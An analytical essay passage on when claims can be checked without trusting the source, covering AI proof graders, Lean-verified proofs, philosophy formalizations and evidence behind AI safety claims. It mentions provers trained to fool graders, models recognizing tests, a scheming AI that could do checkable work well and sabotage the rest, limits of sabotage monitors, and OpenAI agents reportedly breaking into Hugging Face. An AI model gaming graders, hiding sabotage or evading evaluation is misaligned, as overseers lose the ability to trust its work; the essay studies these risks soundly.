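For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, read each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 readings. Mathematicians who graded the results judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The solutions the mathematicians accepted in full had passed all 64 readings, and in the others the system had usually identified real faults.

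This is good evidence that the prover hadn't simply learned to fool its grader, although it comes from only 24 contest problems. A comparison in which the prover beat models from OpenAI and Google on 91 other problems is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the team had trained the prover to get high scores from it.

### What a pass is worth

The chance that a proof passed by an AI grader is correct depends partly on the share of correct proofs among those it grades. Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct proofs and 5% of incorrect ones, so that a pass multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 19. If half the proofs it grades are correct, then 95% of those it passes are correct. If only one in a hundred is correct, as might happen with famous open problems, then only 16% of those it passes are correct.

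A blog post, *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, shows this effect on a small scale. The blogger asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve problems and say when it had failed. A fresh session of the same model then reviewed each proof that it still stood by. By the blogger's own grading, the results were:

| Problems | Wrong proofs | Wrong proofs that passed | Right proofs that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
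| 12 from two olympiads | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 from the Putnam | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős | 6 | 1 | 0 |

About a fifth of the wrong proofs passed in each set, and the reviews didn't reject any correct ones. Yet a Putnam proof that passed was probably right, while a pass meant nothing for the unsolved problems. The Erdős proof that passed relied on a textbook theorem that doesn't exist. When the blogger asked about this theorem in a new session, the model said the theorem was correct, and changed its answer only when it could search the web.

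A prover can also get a wrong proof through by trying many times, as with the bugs in Lean's checkers. Training goes further by changing the prover to produce whatever passes, as happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic. Neither their judge's error rate before training nor the blogger's "about a fifth" measures how often a prover trained this way gets wrong proofs accepted.

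Newer models are much better at finding errors in research papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of papers on arXiv and looked for counterexamples. The researchers had each counterexample verified and classified by severity:

| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
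| --- | --- | --- |
| No counterexample found | 36% | 61% |
| The theorem fails as worded, but the intent is clear | 28% | 22% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |

A grader that rejected every paper in which a theorem, as worded, had a counterexample would have rejected almost two thirds of the older papers, although only 6% had a serious problem. These figures don't show how many errors the model missed, such as bad proofs of true theorems, which a search for counterexamples can't expose.

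The 1.5% for the later papers represents only two papers. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found, which would mean the literature is improving. Alternatively, AI models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments that AI helped to write, which would mean the graders do worse on the papers where checking matters most.

### A 940-page draft

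On November 20, 2026, the day Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another proposed proof in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Alessandro Masullo had worked for about twelve years on the 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*, which claims to prove a broader form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis than the one Alpöge's code covers. Vakil wrote that the draft was "all human, with no AI", that Masullo's former adviser Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months, and that it was "so far looking good". They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before any announcement.

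About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models. *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社), gives details, citing a summary by the mathematician John Baez. One key calculation might be wrong, and an inference elsewhere didn't hold. The part that should have derived the final result contained only placeholder text, with the central theorem neither stated nor proved. Masullo said the draft wasn't fit to submit or circulate and that he knew it had many errors. Conrad said a major revision was under way.

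In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), wrote that he had received several AI "analyses" of the draft. He didn't take them at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. He doubted the proof for other reasons, but added that he could be wrong. His caution about the analyses fits Gehrunger's figures, in which most of the faults were minor. In late November, it was still unclear whether Masullo could repair the faults in the draft.

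### Why a located error is worth more than a pass

Suppose a proof relies on the claim that if 6 divides ab, then 6 must divide a or b. A grader can object by giving the counterexample a = 2 and b = 3, which anyone can confirm without reading the rest of the proof or trusting the grader. But a report of "I found no error" gives readers nothing to check, because a grader could write it even after skipping half the proof.

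One bad line is enough to show that a proof has an error, but showing that it has none requires checking every line. Similarly, a single counterexample is enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, while a proof has to cover every case. DeepSeek's training also depends on this difference. Shao and colleagues observe that judging a reported error is easier than finding one, which is why they could train a meta-verifier to judge such reports reliably enough to replace people.

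Masullo's readers could use the AI reports in the same way. They could look up the final part and see that it was missing without knowing how reliable the models were. Checking the disputed calculation takes an expert, but the expert has to read only that calculation instead of 940 pages. Conrad knows the subject far better than most people who ran those models, yet other people couldn't check his favorable impression without redoing months of reading.

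Finding an error in a proof shows that a step fails as written, but not that the theorem is false or that the author can't repair the step. Some objections, like Scholze and Stix's to Mochizuki's proof, come without a counterexample and can stay in dispute for years. So a novice should give more weight to a numerical counterexample than to an objection that only says a step is unjustified.

A novice can still learn something from "I found no error" if people have tested the grader. They can insert errors into correct proofs and count how many it finds. If it finds 95 out of 100, its failure to find an error in a new proof is some evidence that the proof is correct. But this rate will overstate how well the grader catches errors in proofs by a model trained against it, because training favors the errors the grader misses.

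### Provers that write Lean directly

An AI system that writes its proofs in Lean doesn't need a grader. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported in May 2026 that they had run such a system on all 353 of Erdős's problems that had a formal statement in a public collection. It resolved nine, and nobody had to read the failed attempts on the other 344 because Lean's kernel rejected them.

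Another group worked in ordinary language. Its AI system screened 700 problems that a public database listed as open, and human experts evaluated the results. There were 13 successes, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. Some of the 13 were solutions the AI had found in existing publications, and the database's "open" label wasn't always reliable. So we can't tell from these numbers which method solves more problems. The system could attempt about twice as many because it didn't need formal statements, but the experts had to do the final checking.

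The two methods can also follow one another. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked in 1980 about sums of the form

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

where the whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … grow extremely fast. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia found a proof in ordinary language that such a sum must be irrational if they grow fast enough. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how another AI system then formalized the paper containing this result in 8,513 lines of Lean. After that, a reader who doubted the proof no longer had to rely on Aletheia or on whoever had graded its work. They did have to confirm that the formal theorem was the one Erdős and Graham had asked about.

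### Whether the skill carries over to other subjects

Developers can train AI effectively on mathematics because they can check much of it. It would matter a great deal if this training also improved reasoning about subjects where nobody can check the answers.

The results from early 2025 are discouraging because skill didn't carry over even between related tasks. Models rewarded for correct final answers became excellent at producing them but still wrote poor proofs. Shao and colleagues add that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws. The training sometimes did harm. On Problem 5, a model called QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to the habit of putting a single answer in a box, which makes automatic grading easier.

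AI-written proofs improved once developers such as DeepSeek trained models on proofs, which shows that a fallible grader can be good enough to train on, at least in mathematics. In Mowshowitz's account of the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that the methods behind it will generalize to anything "you can definitely test", including the development of better AI. Even if he's right, his prediction doesn't cover subjects for which nobody has a test.

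There is some reason to expect a benefit there too, because DeepSeek's verifier had to find unjustified steps without seeing a model solution, as people must when they check a legal opinion or a historical argument. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Petrov and colleagues tested this.

Using the same training loop in those subjects would be riskier. The loop began with experts' scores of olympiad proofs, on which experts mostly agree. Where experts disagree, the first verifier would learn the opinions of the experts the developers hired. If later rounds used no human labels, as DeepSeek's last two did, the verifier and the prover could become steadily more confident in those opinions, much like the people in Nguyen's runaway echo chambers.

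## Which features make checking without trust possible, and where else they hold

Mathematicians agree about which olympiad proofs are correct far more than experts on ethics or foreign policy agree about what counts as a good argument. The difference has more to do with proofs than with mathematicians, and arguments in other subjects share some of the features of proofs. Six of these seem to matter:

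- Agreed premises: the prover and the verifier accept the same starting points and rules.
- Complete evidence: everything the verifier needs is in the proof.
- Separate steps: the verifier can check each step without judging the whole argument.
- Cheap checking: checking the proof takes much less work than finding it.
- A readable statement: people can read what the proof establishes and see whether it is what they wanted to know.
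- Resistance to cheating: a prover who tries to get a false claim accepted will almost certainly fail.

The nine cases have them to different degrees:

| Case | Agreed premises | Complete evidence | Separate steps | Cheap checking | Readable statement | Resistance to cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian conjecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| abc conjecture | Yes | Disputed | Not at Corollary 3.12 | No | Yes | No |
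| Kepler conjecture | Yes | Yes | Only for a machine | Only for a machine | Yes | Once formal |
| Collatz "disproof" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because of bugs |
| OpenAI's papers with Lean code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always the paper's claim | For the formal statement |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| seL4 | Yes | No, the hardware matters | Yes | Yes | Mostly | If the assumptions hold |
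| Debate with human judges | Partly | No | If the argument splits up | Yes | Usually | Unproven |
| AI graders | Mostly | Yes | With gaps | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody has accused Mochizuki of cheating. The "no" in the abc row means that a dishonest author could have produced the same impasse.

### What each feature contributes

The proof of the Kepler conjecture shows how much it matters to split an argument into steps that can be checked separately. Hales's referees accepted his premises and had all his text and code, but they couldn't certify the proof. It was verified in the proof assistant HOL Light after Hales's team broke the argument into steps small enough for the program's kernel to check.

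A checker's resistance to cheating matters only when a prover has a reason to look for a way around it. A good record with honest users is therefore much less reassuring once AI systems can search the checker for bugs.

One person can pass a result on to another only when the evidence is complete. The record of a sum-check exchange is not complete evidence, so it convinces only the verifier who picked the random numbers.

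Easy checking is a less fundamental feature. If checking a proof took as much work as finding it, the verifier could find it alone and wouldn't need the prover. Beyond that, the total effort is what matters to a novice, because it determines how many people can run the check, and a novice who can't run it is still better off if thousands of strangers can.

A false claim can pass a check in three ways. A premise may be false, the checker may accept a bad step, or the statement may not mean what people think it means. So for a proof that has passed,

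P(claim is false) ≤ P(false premise) + P(bad step accepted) + P(wrong statement).

Suppose these three probabilities are 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 50. They add up to just over 2%, and nearly all of that comes from the statement. Running another kernel would hardly help, but asking another expert to read the statement might help a lot.

### Mathematics without these features

When several of these features are missing, outsiders judge mathematical claims much as they judge claims in other fields. To decide whether Mochizuki had proved the abc conjecture, they counted his supporters, compared prizes and asked who was close to whom, as they might if two economists disagreed about inflation.

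Mochizuki's proof depends on one corollary, and the specialists who have studied that corollary disagree. This disagreement is probably a bigger obstacle to acceptance than the proof's difficulty. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is about 20 times as long, but mathematicians accept it because different specialists can check different parts of it.

Both cases have the same subject, so subject alone can't explain why outsiders can check some results and not others. These nine cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each feature is.

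### Whether mathematics refutes the feedback argument

Mathematics shows that outsiders can become able to check a claim that only experts could judge before, without any empirical feedback. On November 19, 2026, the public had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two days later, anyone with a big enough computer could confirm that there was one, although no prediction had come true in the meantime. The argument that a field needs feedback to certify its experts therefore depends on a false premise, that outsiders can come to check such claims only through empirical feedback, as when a predicted eclipse arrives.

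One could reply that checking a proof is itself a kind of feedback, since a kernel's rejection of a line reveals an error, much as a bridge's collapse does. On this view, mathematics is a counterexample to the claim that expertise needs empirical feedback, but not to the weaker claim that it needs some error signal, meaning a result that tends to be different when the expert is wrong.

If a kernel's verdict counts as empirical because we have to look at a screen to learn it, then moral philosophy also has empirical feedback, because we have to look at a page to read it. No field would lack such feedback, and the original argument would apply to nothing. The claim that the verdict is empirical resembles a point Tymoczko made about the four-color theorem.

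The weaker claim, that nobody can certify expertise without an error signal, could also become empty if an "error signal" is whatever convinces people. Goldman's formula for the guru's followers suggests a stricter test. The signal must be more likely if the expert's claim is true than if it is false, and a novice needs some reason to think so that doesn't come from that expert. A kernel's approval passes this test, but the agreement of a follower who would believe the guru either way does not.

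If "feedback" means observation of the world, the argument fails, and we can't dismiss a field for lacking experiments without asking whether it has some other check. If "feedback" means any error signal that passes the stricter test, the argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that a complete novice can't verify who the experts are in a field with neither experiments nor independent checks. Morality and aesthetics, which Nguyen considers the most likely cognitive islands, would still be islands.

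The error-signal version seems to be the one worth keeping, because it explains why Shanteau found mathematicians among the good performers. It also explains why outsiders couldn't tell the Italian geometers' true theorems from their false ones, since the error signal came decades too late for a novice of the 1930s.

### From proofs to provers

Someone who has checked a prover's theorems may be tempted to trust the prover about other things. Suppose a prover has submitted n proofs, on problems that somebody else chose, and a kernel has accepted them all. If we start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the next proof is correct is

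(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/2 with no record, and 51/52, or about 98%, after 50 successes and no failures.

The rule assumes that the next problem is like the earlier ones and that the record includes every failure. OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it tried, so anyone who judged it by the published papers alone would greatly overestimate how often it succeeds.

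A novice most needs a record like this when no kernel will check the next proof. The record is also least reliable then, because the prover may have known that a kernel would check the earlier proofs. If a kernel will check the next proof too, the novice can ignore the record. The record is still useful for deciding which proofs are worth checking.

A record of correct proofs is weaker evidence about someone's conjectures. Knowing a subject well helps with both, but the logician Zilber pointed people toward the right mathematics even though his conjectures kept turning out to be false. A perfect record of proofs also doesn't show taste. A short program with no taste at all could print 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on forever, with a formal proof of each. Good advice also requires knowledge that no theorem contains, since a mathematician has to know something about a student to tell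 them which problem to work on.

A record of checked proofs is almost no evidence that the prover is honest. Suppose an honest prover and a dishonest one are equally good at mathematics, and neither can fool the checker. Both will submit correct proofs, so their records will look the same. A better checker makes this problem worse, because a dishonest prover might try to fool a weak one and later be caught.

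To test whether a prover is honest, someone has to give the prover a chance to gain by lying, already know the truth, and keep the prover from realizing it's a test. This is hard with people and may be harder with AI systems, which sometimes recognize tests.

### Gödel's ontological argument

Philosophers also argue from explicit premises, so a proof assistant can check some of their arguments. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used proof assistants to check an argument for the existence of God, in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013). Kurt Gödel, who also proved the incompleteness theorems, showed the argument to the logician Dana Scott in 1970. Scott's version has five axioms about "positive" properties:

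1. For every property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
3. Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is positive.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The proof begins by showing that every positive property could belong to something. If a property couldn't belong to anything, it would imply every other property, because there could be no counterexample. So if such a property were positive, axiom 2 would make every property and its opposite positive, which contradicts axiom 1. Since being God-like is positive, a God-like being is possible.

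In Scott's version, a thing's essence is a property it has that necessarily implies all its other properties. A God-like being has all the positive properties and no others, so being God-like is its essence. A thing has necessary existence if there must be something with its essence. By axiom 5, any God-like being has necessary existence. So it is possible that there must be a God-like being. In the logic philosophers most often use for necessity, anything possibly necessary is true, so a God-like being exists.

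The proof assistants confirmed that this conclusion follows, and another program found that Scott's axioms are consistent. But Gödel's own axioms contradict each other, because his definition of an essence doesn't require a thing to have the property that is its essence. The contradiction went unnoticed for about 40 years, until an automated prover called LEO-II found it.

The contradiction starts with the property of being different from itself. Nothing could have this property, so it implies every other property. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything. If a thing had necessary existence, something would then have to be different from itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But necessary existence is positive by axiom 5, and every positive property could belong to something. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reproduces Gödel's two handwritten pages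 and highlights the axioms that lead to the contradiction.

This is a success for machine checking in philosophy, and a novice can verify it in a few minutes. But checking Scott's version settled only whether the conclusion follows from the axioms. People still disagree about whether the axioms are true. Axiom 1, for example, implies that either having brown eyes or not having them is positive, and it isn't obvious that either should be.

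The axioms also imply that everything true had to be true, which philosophers call modal collapse. If it rained in Paris yesterday, then a God-like being has the property of existing while it is true that it rained there. Its essence implies all its properties, and there must be something with that essence, so it had to rain in Paris yesterday. Critics take this as a reason to reject at least one of the axioms.

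Other philosophers have changed the axioms or definitions to avoid this result. *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) compares Scott's version with C. Anthony Anderson's and Melvin Fitting's variants, which avoid it. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) continues work on the problem. The proof assistant shows what each set of axioms implies, so someone who rejects the conclusion knows which premises to examine. In the inequality above, it makes the chance of a bad step tiny but doesn't change the chance of a false premise.

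### Why philosophers do not converge

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2015) argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions far less than scientists have. Part of his evidence is a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that he ran with David Bourget. In it, 73% accepted or leaned toward atheism and 15% theism. On whether the mind is physical, 56% leaned toward yes and 27% toward no.

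Chalmers thinks arguments work differently in mathematics and philosophy. A mathematician who rejects a theorem has to find a mistake in the proof, because everyone accepts the axioms. A philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject a premise without giving up much else. So good arguments in philosophy tend to make disagreements more sophisticated rather than end them.

People can converge on an answer that nobody has certified. A thousand followers of Goldman's guru agree with one another, but their agreement shouldn't impress anyone. Disagreement also doesn't mean that nobody knows the answer. Some philosophers may well be right about free will and have excellent reasons, but a novice can't tell which ones, as the narrower feedback argument predicts.

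Philosophers sometimes agree quickly when somebody finds a counterexample. Many used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in a three-page paper, and most philosophers gave up the definition. In a well-known case of the same kind, someone reads the correct time from a clock without knowing that it stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. Their belief is true and justified, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge. Such counterexamples convince novices as well as experts, but only because most of them share that judgment, so they can't help with questions where people's judgments differ.

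### Claims that an AI system is safe

Claims about the safety of AI systems have even fewer of these features than Gödel's argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning goals or behavior in an AI system that its developers didn't intend. The section is organized around eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, so it looks a little like a proof. But most of the claims are about how likely something is, and no fixed rule determines how to combine them.

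For example, claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment throughout its behavior that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic gives four grounds for this: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these particular models, and its assessment of their alignment. Two of these grounds support only "unlikely", and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they are partly independent, because combining them adds little if the same hidden fault could escape all four.

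METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

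Suppose an assessment finds nothing alarming in 95% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones. A reassuring result multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only 1.9. If the assessment missed 1% of dangerous models instead, the same result would multiply the odds by 95. METR is unsure how often the methods would miss a dangerous model. This is hard to measure because nobody has a collection of dangerous models of the relevant kind to test the methods on.

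METR had raised similar concerns before. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but noted that the evaluations could miss misaligned reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough, because a model may notice when people are testing it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different argument, about AI that automates research, and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

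The October reviewers were in much the same position as Hales's referees, who believed the theorem but wouldn't certify the proof. But Hales had published his argument and made the code available. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal report, and examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone couldn't have discovered this. The reviewers' access was also limited to the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

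More access doesn't solve this problem for readers. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose when its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

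Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge the investigators' reasoning and competence for themselves. This would make safety claims about as transferable as results in experimental physics.

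Cotra's example is METR's report on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. She says a careful reader's interpretation of that report is about as good as her own, even though METR didn't share its prompts or code. It is probably easier to be this open about a past incident than about a company's current research methods. The guaranteed safe AI proposal would make safety claims precise enough to prove, but people would then have to trust the model of the world behind the proof.

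### Which alignment research people can evaluate

AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People would then have to judge research by systems that may know more than they do. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three kinds according to how people can evaluate it:

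| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a clear measure improved | Making a model cheaper to train |
| Normal science | Use experiments, predictions and mathematical checks | Testing whether a monitor notices sabotage |
| Conceptual research | Think about it | Predicting what a much more capable AI system would do |

Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people have strong, well-established ways of evaluating it. The classification depends on how research is evaluated rather than how much thought it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't classify it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. This distinction, which groups experiments with formal methods and separates both from philosophy, is close to the error-signal version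 of the feedback argument.

Carlsmith proposes starting with alignment research that people can evaluate by experiments or formal methods, and having AI systems do a huge amount of it. Some of that work would improve the tools for evaluating other research. People could judge a piece of research directly, perhaps with help from other AI systems, as in debate. They could also judge the system that produced it, by studying how its behavior on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't.

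Judging the system means judging a prover by its proofs, with all the problems that involves. The inference is weakest if the system is scheming, meaning that it deliberately and secretly works against its developers. A scheming system could do excellent work wherever people can check it and sabotage the rest. Carlsmith recognizes this and says developers would need higher standards of evaluation, or some way to detect or prevent scheming. He also doubts that help from AI can make up for every lack of knowledge. It seems hard to him, for instance, to help an average online worker evaluate new research in string theory. Overall, he thinks safe automation has "a real shot" but could plausibly fail.

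*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, is more pessimistic. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, helped to propose AI debate. The paper argues that the plan could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment even if the AI systems aren't scheming. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so the results will contain errors that nobody detects.

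In fuzzy tasks, people can also make mistakes when they combine results that are individually correct. Suppose ten tests each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten tests rely on the same mistaken idea of what a dangerous model looks like, the chance is still 10%. A researcher who wrongly assumed the tests were independent could report each one accurately and still underestimate the overall risk by a factor of a billion. No single experiment would reveal this mistake.

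Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that fuzzy or conceptual work is harder to evaluate. They differ mainly over how far progress on checkable work can help with fuzzy or conceptual work. DeepSeek's graders are some evidence for Carlsmith's view, since a fallible grader was good enough to train a much better prover. But the graders' training began with mostly reliable scores, which people may not be able to supply for a fuzzy task.

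Carlsmith's plan seems most promising where researchers can create test cases with known answers. For example, they can hide 100 acts of sabotage in a codebase and count how many an AI monitor finds. A critic can repeat the experiment, so nobody has to trust the monitor or its developers. But a monitor that finds 95 of them might not find 95% of the sabotage attempted by a more capable AI system, which might attempt kinds of sabotage the researchers didn't think of.
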